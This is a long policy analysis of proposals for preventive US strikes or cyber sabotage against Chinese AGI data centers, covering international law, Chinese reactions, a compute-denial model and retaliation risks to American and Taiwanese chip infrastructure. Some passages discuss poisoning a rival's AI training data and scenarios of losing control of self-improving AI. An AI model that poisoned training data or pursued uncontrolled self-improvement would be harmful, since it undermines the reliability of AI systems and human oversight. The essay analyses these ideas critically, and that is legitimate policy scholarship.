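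A government would mainly consider a strike in the middle two phases, and its task would be different in each. While China was on the cusp of AGI, an attacker could try to destroy the cluster training the model. Once the model was finished, China could run copies at many sites, and an attacker would have to find most of them. That gives a worried government a reason to strike before AGI exists, when it knows least about what the system will be able to do.

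The executive summary makes nine recommendations, none of which mentions a strike. The closest is to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Stokes also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, to raise AGI in talks with allies and with China, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

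An exercise doesn't commit a government to anything, and similar ones have already taken place. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a game in which participants learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then discuss options and recommend a course of action to the president.

Stokes's report urges the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or "kinetic" measures, meaning physical attacks, could keep China from reaching AGI first. China is behind, but he points to its progress in robotics and thinks it could make a surprise breakthrough. In that case, he writes, the government should consider military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before the system is finished.

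He warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries, and that the government would have to weigh the risk of a general war. He is less worried about sabotage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

Stokes recommends preparing for a decision on whether to strike, but he doesn't recommend a strike. Chinese planners who learned of the preparation would still have to take it into account, because a government that has already worked out which sites it would attack, and on what evidence, can strike sooner than one that hasn't.

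### The September event and the headlines

Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, saying that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need before taking such measures. Two reports differ on the purpose of that intelligence. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), cites the South China Morning Post and says the intelligence would provide grounds for acting. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (愛傳媒), says it would help officials judge whether extreme measures were necessary. In the first account, the agencies would be building a case for a strike. The second is much easier to defend because they would still be deciding whether a strike was necessary, as a claim of self-defense requires.

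At the same event he compared this work to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and reasoned from the science to the policy. He was talking about how officials come to understand a technology, but a Shanghai video report, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), presented the comparison as part of his case for preventive strikes. In the report, Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, objected that Americans were treating AGI as a nuclear weapon to contain. He said that AGI would underlie nearly all future technology, much as the internet does now, and that nobody would call the internet a weapon.

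Peng's objection doesn't fully answer the people who want to stop a rival's AGI, because they mostly fear the weapons it might help design. But it does point to a difference from the nuclear cases. Everyone knows what kind of weapon an enrichment plant's product could go into, even though the plant also has civilian uses, while the weapon people fear from AGI may not have been invented yet.

Elsewhere, headlines were blunter than the report. The German technology site WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) announced a "crazy proposal" that the United States bomb China's AGI data centers. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the idea a recommendation. CNAS's own newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), described the report the day before the event without mentioning strikes. A commentary from CNAS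 (2025) had already described a debate that ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption, and had urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

### Replies in the United States and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack a site because of how China "might or might not" use it in the future. The UN panel of 2004 had made much the same objection to preventive force in general.

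The most detailed threat from China came on September 5 from Hu Xijin, the former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper. According to 愛傳媒, he argued that China should treat an American attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American military bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the American homeland. He also called for a stronger Chinese nuclear arsenal, which he regards as the final trump card in any military confrontation with the United States.

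No Chinese ministry seems to have responded publicly to the report. Guancha (观察者网) came closest to an official answer by restating Beijing's general position that AI should serve people, humans must keep control of its military uses, and countries should not turn technology into a weapon or a reason to form blocs. It added that competition in technology does not justify war, and conceded that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government.

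Hu's article is also weak evidence of what China would do, because he holds no office that would let him order an attack and he loses little if China never does what he proposes. Iran's threats against technology companies were more credible, because the Revolutionary Guards made them, had the drones to carry them out and were attacking again within about a day. Hu's article is more useful as evidence of the case a Chinese government could make to its own public after an attack, and of the pressure it might face to do more than protest.

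Hu used a looser standard when he judged Stokes. He argued that readers shouldn't dismiss the American proposal as one man's fantasy, because Stokes had worked on national security in government and now does research at an influential think tank. An American could say something similar about Hu, who ran a state newspaper. If each side treats the other's commentators as a guide to official plans, two people with no authority to start a war could make both governments more afraid that one is coming.

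Hu says he doesn't want a war and that only the prospect of very heavy losses will prevent one. In the threshold model's terms, he is trying to raise R, the retaliation the United States would expect. A commentator's threat probably adds little to R, since American officials considering bombing China would already expect a severe response. Hu's list of targets is more informative than the threat itself because it specifically includes American data centers. Iranian officials answered the attack on Bank Sepah mainly by threatening banks, and a news agency's list extended the threat to technology companies.

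An American bombing of a Chinese data center would give China a right of self-defense whether or not Beijing called it a declaration of war. The bases that launched the attack would be the easiest of Hu's targets to justify, while "the homeland" is too broad to assess. To justify attacking an American data center, China would have to show that the site served the military campaign and that destroying it helped to end the attack. But Washington would struggle to argue that an attack on its data centers was unjustified, because it would just have treated China's as fair targets.

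### Whether approaching AGI could be an armed attack

To defend a preventive strike before the Security Council, the United States would have to argue that China's progress toward AGI amounted to an armed attack or an imminent one. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen found it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would meet that threshold, or even count as a use of force against the United States. The article is based on a chapter in a 2024 book and concerns AI research in general, so they were not judging a country about to reach AGI.

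Their conclusion probably holds for AGI too. An armed attack is an act by one state against another, and developing a capability is not yet using it. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that international law sets no limit on a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. If China may lawfully build missiles that can reach American cities, it is hard to see how training a model that might later design better missiles could be an armed attack.

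Stokes's analysis makes the legal case even harder. He argues in CNAS's report that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might prove unworkable. He also lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Only new military capabilities lead fairly directly to an armed attack. Faster Chinese growth gives no right of self-defense, even though it might worry Washington more than a new missile would. Loss of control would be a disaster for China too, and the right of self-defense applies to attacks and does not obviously cover accidents.

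Hendrycks and Khoja make the best case on the other side. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might escape nuclear deterrence, so its rivals would see it as an imminent threat to their existence. Sabotage, they say, would be a "proportionate and justifiable response" to a bid for complete power. On this view, Corn and Jensen's test would require a state to wait until it could no longer defend itself.

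A frightened government may well reason this way, but the argument changes the meaning of the legal terms. In law, an attack is imminent if it is about to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival that will soon be able to attack whenever it likes and may never choose to. They also judge proportionality by the size of the rival's bid for power, while the legal test is how much force a state needs to stop an attack. Because they are writing mainly about strategy and how norms might change, these differences make their argument less useful to a legal adviser more than they refute it.

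Even as strategy, their argument doesn't support a strike at the point that concerns Stokes. They are two of the leading advocates of preventive sabotage, but they consider AGI too vague a threshold for threatening it and would draw the line at a recursion. Chinese companies that were close to AGI through ordinary research, with people still in charge, would not yet have crossed that line.

The United States could have a much stronger claim to self-defense if its spies obtained a Chinese order to use the new system against American nuclear forces within days of its completion. Washington could then argue that a strike was its last chance to stop an attack. That argument would rest mostly on the order, because evidence of AGI would not be enough without a plan to attack. Evidence of an equally firm plan to use conventional missiles would support self-defense in much the same way.

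A strike would also have to be necessary, which is difficult to show when the same report recommends alternatives. If the United States could steal or copy Chinese AGI after its completion, bombing the training cluster beforehand would not be its last chance to avoid falling behind. Talks are another alternative. According to Stokes, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Frelinger and Mueller's plan for greater resilience is a third alternative. If the United States could withstand whatever a rival's AGI made possible, it would not need to stop the rival from building it.

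### Applying the rule to the United States

A government that bombed Chinese data centers on these grounds would be relying on a general rule, even if it never stated one. The rule is roughly that a state may attack a rival's data centers if the rival is close to AGI, AGI might give the rival a decisive advantage, and milder measures seem unlikely to stop it. This rule is not specific to China. Stokes sometimes writes in general terms too. Wilkins quotes him on how a "laggard state" could try to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems."

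China is the laggard state for now. The United States is several months ahead in frontier models, according to an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that 观察者网 says Stokes cites. If that lead holds, the United States will be the first country on the cusp of AGI, and China will be the first that can appeal to the rule. The rule would be useful to Washington only if China made a surprise breakthrough.

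The small size of the lead also matters. A government that is a few months behind may expect to catch up and see little reason to risk a war. But it may also fear that a lead of a few months will be decisive if progress suddenly accelerates. Both considerations would apply equally to an American government that had fallen behind, so the size of the gap can't justify an American strike without also justifying a Chinese one.

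Stokes himself accepts a version of this reasoning when he argues that stealing Chinese AGI technology would be justified "legally and normatively" because China has allegedly stolen American intellectual property for years. By this logic, a state that does something to others loses its standing to complain when they do it back. If that holds for theft, it's hard to see why it wouldn't hold for bombing, and a Chinese official could make the same argument after an American strike.

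The argument works as justification for both theft and bombing, but the legal half of his claim is weaker. No general rule of international law forbids espionage as such, so the United States doesn't need China's past thefts as an excuse to spy. Bombing is forbidden unless an exception applies, and an earlier wrong by the other side isn't one.

### Regime type, safety and stated intent

An American government would probably deny that the two cases are alike. It would most naturally argue that an elected government restrained by courts and a free press is less likely than the Chinese Communist Party to use AGI to dominate others. Many American allies would agree, and some might forgive an American strike that they would condemn from China. Regime type also seems to influence attackers, since Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking the nuclear facilities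 of highly autocratic governments.

The UN Charter, however, does not distinguish between states by regime type. In 1986 the International Court of Justice treated a government's ideology as a political matter, not a legal ground for force. The distinction would not reassure Beijing either, since American democracy did not prevent the United States from attacking Iran two days after a round of nuclear talks. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that assurances between great powers are worth little. They give the example that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. An argument from regime type can divide international opinion, but it can't persuade the country that has to decide whether to strike back.

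Safety is a better distinction, because a reckless laboratory would be dangerous in any country. The United States could argue that Chinese developers were about to lose control of a system that American developers would have handled more carefully. If outside inspectors confirmed this, other governments would have some reason to treat the two projects differently. But the argument would then depend on how each country behaved, and it could also be used against the United States whenever American developers were the more careless. Without outside inspection, a country that judged its own projects safe and its rival's unsafe would be unlikely to convince anyone who didn't already trust it.

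The fear of losing control also applies first to whoever is ahead, since they will probably be the first to attempt a recursion. The United States leads now, so a safety rule that permits force would apply mainly to American laboratories, unless they could show that they had stopped short of a recursion.

Stated intent is probably the worst test for the United States to propose, because a Chinese lawyer could quote Americans at length as evidence of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes self-improving AI as the dominant theory among American laboratories of how to reach AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley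 sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT.

China's intentions are less clear. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers are more focused on several other AI races, including one for efficient models, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. According to an article in China-US Focus, China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. Stokes thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

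Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues, to the contrary, that the Chinese state now regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. The views differ partly because people who read only official documents find less interest in AGI than people who also look at what companies do. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese laboratories may take what Americans would regard as steps toward AGI without describing them that way. A foreign analyst could easily overlook a serious Chinese effort, or mistake more modest research for one.

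Even if the Jamestown Foundation is right, China's stated aims would only match those of American companies. The United States could reasonably reply that an executive's ambitions aren't a government's war plans, but the same is true of Alibaba's executives as of Anthropic's. If Washington answers that Beijing conceals its real intentions, it is relying on suspicion instead of stated intent, and Beijing could do the same.

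A distinction based on a state's own restraint would still hold if the two countries were swapped. In 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, but he wanted them to do so to enforce a worldwide halt that also bound their own laboratories. A country that had stopped its own development and opened its data centers to inspectors could object to a rival's project without condemning its own. The United States can't make that argument while its companies are trying to reach AGI first and its analysts advise the government on how to keep China from doing so.

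### Cyber sabotage after the names change

Corn and Jensen's argument about sabotage still works well if the countries are reversed, because it rests on rules that bind every state. They focus on data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data so that the model produces unreliable results. Data poisoning probably isn't a use of force, but it could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Its legality therefore depends more on the purpose of the operation than on the act of corrupting the data. A U.S. operation meant to dictate China's choices might be unlawful, but a carefully designed one that only impeded Chinese progress might not be. Corn and Jensen say they aren't advocating such operations, and they want lawyers to judge each one separately.

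The test is a problem for anyone who wants to stop China from reaching AGI, because whether to develop a technology looks like the sort of choice a state is entitled to make. MAIM makes this worse. Its supporters want to use sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far and should change course, and adding a demand makes the coercion easier to see. A secret operation that China blames on a software error is easier to defend as lawful, but it does nothing to deter China from trying again.

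If China poisoned an American company's training data and delayed its next model by several months, by the same reasoning this probably wouldn't be a use of force, and it might not be unlawful intervention either. Corn and Jensen think that whether data falls within a state's protected sphere may depend on whether it is private or public. If American lawyers argued that private companies' research falls outside that sphere, Chinese companies would be easier to sabotage, but the argument could end up protecting Chinese AI better than American AI. The leading American laboratories are private companies too, while the Chinese state, according to the Jamestown Foundation, builds computing centers itself.

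If the United States were the victim of sabotage, Washington might also struggle to accept Stokes's view that such an attack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Ruining one training run is much less serious than the cyberattacks for which American officials have threatened a nuclear response, but a government that believed AGI would decide the balance of power might disagree. China could wrongly make the same assumption about American restraint.

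Both countries have experience of peacetime sabotage, and the United States has been both target and saboteur. In the Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen recall that German agents blew up war supplies in New York harbor in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. In the early 1980s, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software, which they say eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. They use this history to show that states treat sabotage as a tool of peacetime policy, which would apply equally to Chinese sabotage in the United States.

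The legal effect of a first act of sabotage depends on which rule, if any, it breaks. If American data poisoning is neither force nor intervention, it gives China no new right, but China was already free to do the same. If the operation is coercive enough to count as intervention, China may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make another state stop breaking the law. Corn and Jensen conclude that the United States usually couldn't take countermeasures against Chinese AI, because China's research isn't an intervention in American affairs. An unlawful American operation would thus give China a legal ground for sabotaging American AI that the United States now mostly lacks against China.

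## American data centers as targets for retaliation

If the United States bombed or sabotaged Chinese data centers, it would help make such attacks normal, and it has far more potential targets than any other country. The risk to the United States would depend on what its rivals could hit in return and how quickly it could rebuild.

### Where the world's AI compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though some of their chips are in other countries.

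China's share is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from the demands of China's AI workloads that the country has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. It also reports an estimate of about 2.7 million by Aqib Zakaria, who counted the supply of chips. Either figure would be roughly 14 percent of the world total. But Zakaria's count includes smuggled chips and an estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, which they would probably lose at the start of a conflict. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its median estimate is about a third of China's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because the country publishes so little.

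American compute is also increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites around the world held 44 percent of all AI compute by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest campuses, all in the United States, now hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. That is almost twice the 2.5 million or so that its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted at 13 large American sites about a year earlier. The two largest campuses together have nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk found in all of China.

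Chinese sites seem to be smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth as many as the largest American campus. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counted 633 large and hyperscale data centers in China in 2023, a year into a state program called "East Data, West Compute," though most were probably built for ordinary cloud services. An American planner would thus face many modest sites that outsiders know little about, while the most valuable American sites are few, enormous and well documented.

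### American sites abroad

Companies build data centers abroad partly because an AI system answers faster when it runs near its users. Training doesn't have to happen near users, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out, so the most valuable work could stay in the United States. But the agreements President Trump announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 cover frontier AI data centers. If companies build them, some of the most important American AI assets will be in a region where Iran has already attacked Amazon.

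The Gulf's main attraction is speed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data center takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting any delays from the war with Iran. A one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

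Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tested how war would affect returns in the UAE. In their short-war scenario, returns fall to 1.7 percent below those in the United States. In their prolonged one, construction takes a year longer, insurers charge 1 percent of capital costs a year, and the UAE drops from first to sixth of the ten countries compared, 7.8 percent behind the United States. That penalty is surprisingly small for building in a war zone, and it may be too small, because they also cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf had risen to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage. A company that insured a whole site at that price would pay far more than they assumed.

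Brookings warns that host governments could gain leverage over the United States, and that Washington might have to make new commitments to defend the data centers they host. No agreement with a host government can guarantee a data center's physical safety. The more frontier computing American companies move to the Gulf, the more the United States will need other states to treat data centers as off limits. An American strike on a Chinese data center would make it harder to ask them to do so.

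American and Chinese companies have invested heavily in data centers in Johor, Malaysia. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, find it difficult to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but think Beijing could use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their sites there. The United States would then lose some of its compute without a military attack.

### What China could do in reply

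Vogt and Kollars also think that being inside the United States or China protects a data center from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. China's conventional forces have limited ability to strike the continental United States. Its nuclear missiles can reach it, but using one against a data center would invite nuclear retaliation, and American commanders who detected an incoming long-range missile might not know whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. A retaliatory Chinese strike on a data center in the American mainland would therefore probably be either small or extremely dangerous for both countries.

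However, even small-scale retaliation can hurt. Disabling one campus that cost tens of billions of dollars might be enough to make the United States regret striking China, although China would have to destroy a great many sites to stop American AI development.

A rival is more likely to retaliate against American data centers with cyber operations than with physical strikes. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by MAIM's proponents, said that if China were about to reach superintelligence first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on its data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might be expected to do something similar. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that security at the leading American laboratories fell far short of what they would need against a determined state. It also warned about insiders and about imported components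 that a foreign government might have tampered with. China might be able to do serious damage once, but companies would then isolate their most sensitive clusters and screen their staff more carefully.

A rival might retaliate without attacking a data center. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that information campaigns could amplify public resentment of data centers and of the electricity and water projects that supply them. Brookings reports that some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centers and that several states are considering statewide ones. In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay moves the United States from second place to fifth among countries competing for data centers. Most opposition to data centers has local causes, such as power prices, so American officials would struggle to tell how much a foreign campaign had added to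 it, and even more to justify a response.

American data centers overseas are the easiest for China to reach with conventional weapons, and Hu Xijin's list of targets included those in the Asia-Pacific. But they are in countries that would not have attacked China. Bombing them would give those countries their own right of self-defense and might bring them into the war. Iran accepted those risks in the Gulf when it was already under heavy bombardment, but China has much more trade and diplomatic influence to lose.

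China's limited reach makes an American first strike more tempting. In the threshold model, R, the harm from retaliation, includes attacks on bases, satellites and banks, and the chance of nuclear war, so an official in Washington who thinks only about data centers may underestimate it. Patell and Guest argue that restraint serves the United States' own interests, because a preventive war with a peer would probably be extremely damaging to it. To deter attacks on American AI, *AI Security Priorities* proposes a detailed, mostly classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement.

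### A model of compute denial

A 2026 quantitative model estimates how long attacks on AI compute would delay the United States or China. Its author notes that the work predates, and does not represent, the views of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs. The disclaimer matters because the results pose a problem for MAIM.

The attacker in the model wants to keep its rival from training an AI system above a certain level for as long as possible. The two levels considered are an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and superintelligence. The model represents each as an amount of "effective compute," which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation therefore doubles effective compute without any new chips.

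The author takes the growth of the world's physical compute from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and takes most of the detail on how countries divide it and how much sits in large clusters from Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at 14 percent, ChinaTalk's figure, and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the author expects the United States to restrict imports, smuggling and rented access. The model of software progress, in which more compute leads to better algorithms, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author then removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the victim reaches each level.

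| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | Most production of advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip supply, once | Not much more peak delay, but attacks stay effective until later in AI development |
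| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

A country that lost 90 percent of its AI compute could recover quickly if its new chips kept arriving on schedule. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Suppose a country's stock of compute grows at that rate. Losing 90 percent would return it to its level of about 30 months earlier, but the chips due in the next nine months would equal everything it had before the attack. If they arrived on schedule, the country would regain its old level in a little over eight months. A year and a half after the attack, it would be only about three months behind its original schedule.

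Attacks on chip supply work better because they prevent future deliveries. But they work best early, before most of the chips the victim will need have been made, and at that stage nobody has good evidence that the victim's AI will be dangerous. By the time such evidence appears, most of the chips are already in place.

The victim can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of it, and of everything built later, to the leading company, which uses it all for research instead of serving customers. Pooling almost cancels out the effect of the medium attack. After a weaker attack, it can leave the leading company with more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. For instance, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might frighten Washington into speeding it up.

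The author found no scenario in which an attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and suggests a rough range of one to five years for such attacks in general. A state that keeps racing would still reach superintelligence eventually. By a conservative estimate, an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets in the rival's homeland and the chip supply chain.

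The United States would find it very difficult to attack China's AI data centers, and the author considers a Chinese attack on American ones almost infeasible. China would have more targets to destroy and less ability to project force overseas. It also depends on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, so an attack on the supply chain behind American AI would damage its own. If the United States then replied in proportion, China would end up further behind than before.

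The author also doubts that the time gained would be worth much. A government that had just lost its data centers would probably put its AI projects in hardened sites under military or intelligence supervision and trust the attacker less.

### How far to trust the model

The three-year limit depends heavily on the forecast of software progress, which assumes that AI systems will soon speed up AI research. Attacks will delay a rival even less than the model's estimate if researchers can keep finding better algorithms with few chips, and more if they need huge clusters to test their ideas. If there is no intelligence explosion, progress would depend much more on adding chips, so an attacker could hold a rival back for longer. But a lead of a few months would also be less dangerous, so the attacker would have less reason to strike.

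*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without a numerical model. It argues that sabotage can slow AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make very large data centers unnecessary. This argument adds only modest support because it relies on some of the same trends continuing.

Rebuilding would probably be harder than the model assumes. The author admits that private investors and insurers would be wary of replacing billion-dollar sites that had just been bombed, and assumes that the government would pay if necessary. The government would have to pay a lot, since the largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Chips also need buildings with power, which take about two years. The victim couldn't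 easily order extra chips either. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the AI buildout and says new factories take years. If the stock of chips doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, a country that lost 90 percent would need nearly 17 months to regain its old level.

Pooling looks realistic in that Washington would have few owners to deal with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, and a few companies own most of the rest. But the model completes the transfer in the month of the attack, while real companies would have to break contracts and cut off customers. Chips scattered over many sites are also less useful for one large training run than the same number in one place. And the laboratories' share may grow rapidly over the next few years, leaving less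 to pool.

The target count, however, may be too low. Even if all 86 sites in Epoch AI's September figures were American, they would hold only about three-fifths of the compute in the United States. Destroying 90 percent of that compute would take many more than a few dozen attacks, which strengthens the argument that it isn't practical.

Forecasts disagree on whether China's share will decline. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a rise from around 11 percent to around 15 percent by 2031, while the denial model projects a fall to 9 percent. Epoch AI's work on Huawei fits the lower figure better. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output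 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. With a 15 percent share, China would have more to lose and more to rebuild with, but the United States would still be far ahead.

### Whether the leader should fear reciprocity

The United States arguably has the most to lose from a norm that permits strikes on AI data centers, because it owns the most of them. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share, according to Epoch AI. The United States is also likely to be the first country to build the kind of AI that the norm would allow others to attack.

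On the other reading, the United States could withstand an exchange of strikes better than anyone else. Suppose each side destroys 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Measured against the total before the strikes, the American share falls from 72 percent to 67 and China's from 10 to 5, so the American advantage grows from about seven to one to more than thirteen to one. If each destroys half of what the other has, the ratio doesn't change. China would have to destroy 62 of America's 72 percentage points, and lose nothing itself, to reach parity. The United States should also recover faster, because it has priority access to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply as the United States.

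The second reading is persuasive if total compute decides the contest, but other factors may matter more. The American lead in frontier models is only several months. An eight-month delay is minor in the denial model, but it would erase that lead if China struck first and kept its own clusters. China couldn't destroy 90 percent of American compute, but if one company was about to reach superintelligence at one campus, losing that campus might cause a similar delay. The length of the delay would depend more on whether another company could quickly take over than on how many chips the country had left.

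Both readings also leave out states that have almost no AI compute. Iran had few data centers to lose when it attacked Amazon's. Vogt and Kollars think Russia may come to see data centers in northern Europe as strategic targets. The paper on the denial model describes a hypothetical nuclear power with no AI industry that threatens both American and Chinese projects to get a say in what they build. Such states could cite an American strike on China as a precedent, and the United States couldn't deter them by threatening their clusters.

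More evidence could settle parts of this disagreement. The United States would have less to fear if its companies could move a training run between campuses within weeks, if investors kept funding construction after an attack, and if China's share continued to fall. It would have more to fear if frontier training became concentrated in two or three campuses or moved to the Gulf, or if a lead of a few months proved decisive. On present figures, the second reading seems right about a long contest with China in which chips keep arriving and both sides attack only data centers. A real conflict seems unlikely to stay within those limits, and the first reading fits most other kinds of conflict better.

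### Hardening and dispersal

The United States could reduce the damage from retaliation by protecting its data centers or spreading its computing over more of them. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses among the options, but considers them costly and doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Dispersal probably helps more. In the Gulf, the Amazon customers who could run their services from another region did best.

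Hardening or dispersing American data centers can look like preparation for a first strike. If American clusters can survive retaliation, R falls for the United States, and attacking China becomes less risky. Beijing can see the construction but can't tell whether Washington is guarding against a first strike or preparing to launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja wanted states to avoid visible hardening partly for this reason. Dispersal also makes inspection harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state which suspects its rival of hiding its best work may strike the wrong data center and risk nuclear war without stopping that work.

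Some outsiders already describe China's dispersal of computing in military terms. In December 2025 China switched on a network that links 40 cities and is supposed to work at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure is a claim about the network, and training a frontier model across a continent would be a much harder test. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by the data-center company Introl, called distributed computing a "strategic weapon" in its headline. But China also has economic reasons to connect distant cities. American companies have their own economic reasons to build in the countryside, where Vogt and Kollars say 67 percent of new American facilities will go. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommended remote sites so that strikes would kill fewer people, and cheap energy is producing much the same result independently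 of that advice.

Some forms of protection are much less ambiguous than others. Backup capacity for banks and hospitals reduces harm to civilians without hiding any AI development, while an underground training cluster closed to inspectors is alarming whatever its owner intends. A rival is also less likely to panic over years of construction than over a sudden transfer of work to protected sites during a crisis. Keeping frontier training out of the Gulf would be among the least provocative steps open to the United States. It would deny Iran and others an easy target and leave the big American campuses as visible to China as they are now, though companies would lose Gulf funding and the speed of building there.

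## Taiwanese chip factories as targets for retaliation

China would find it hard to hit a data center in Texas with conventional weapons, and trying might start a nuclear war. Most of the factories that make the data center's chips are much easier to reach, because they are in Taiwan, across a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. If the United States bombed Chinese data centers, Beijing might retaliate against these factories to cut off the supply of new chips to American data centers. This would harm Taiwan even though it had not launched the original attack.

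### How much the United States depends on Taiwan

Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's semiconductors, but *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced capacity for logic chips, which do calculations, at roughly 90 to 92 percent. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the dominant company, making chips that Nvidia, Apple and others design.

TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, though far fewer than in Taiwan. Handel Jones, who runs a chip-industry market research firm, compared the two for the New York Times in December 2026, and the Taiwanese news site SETN (2026) reported his figures. The figures are in wafers, the silicon discs from which a factory cuts chips. A smaller number of nanometers means a newer manufacturing process.

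| TSMC's advanced chipmaking | Taiwan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 250,000 to 300,000 | About 30,000 |
| Newest process in use | 2 nanometers | 4 nanometers |
| Newest process expected by the third quarter of 2027 | 1.6 nanometers | 3 nanometers |

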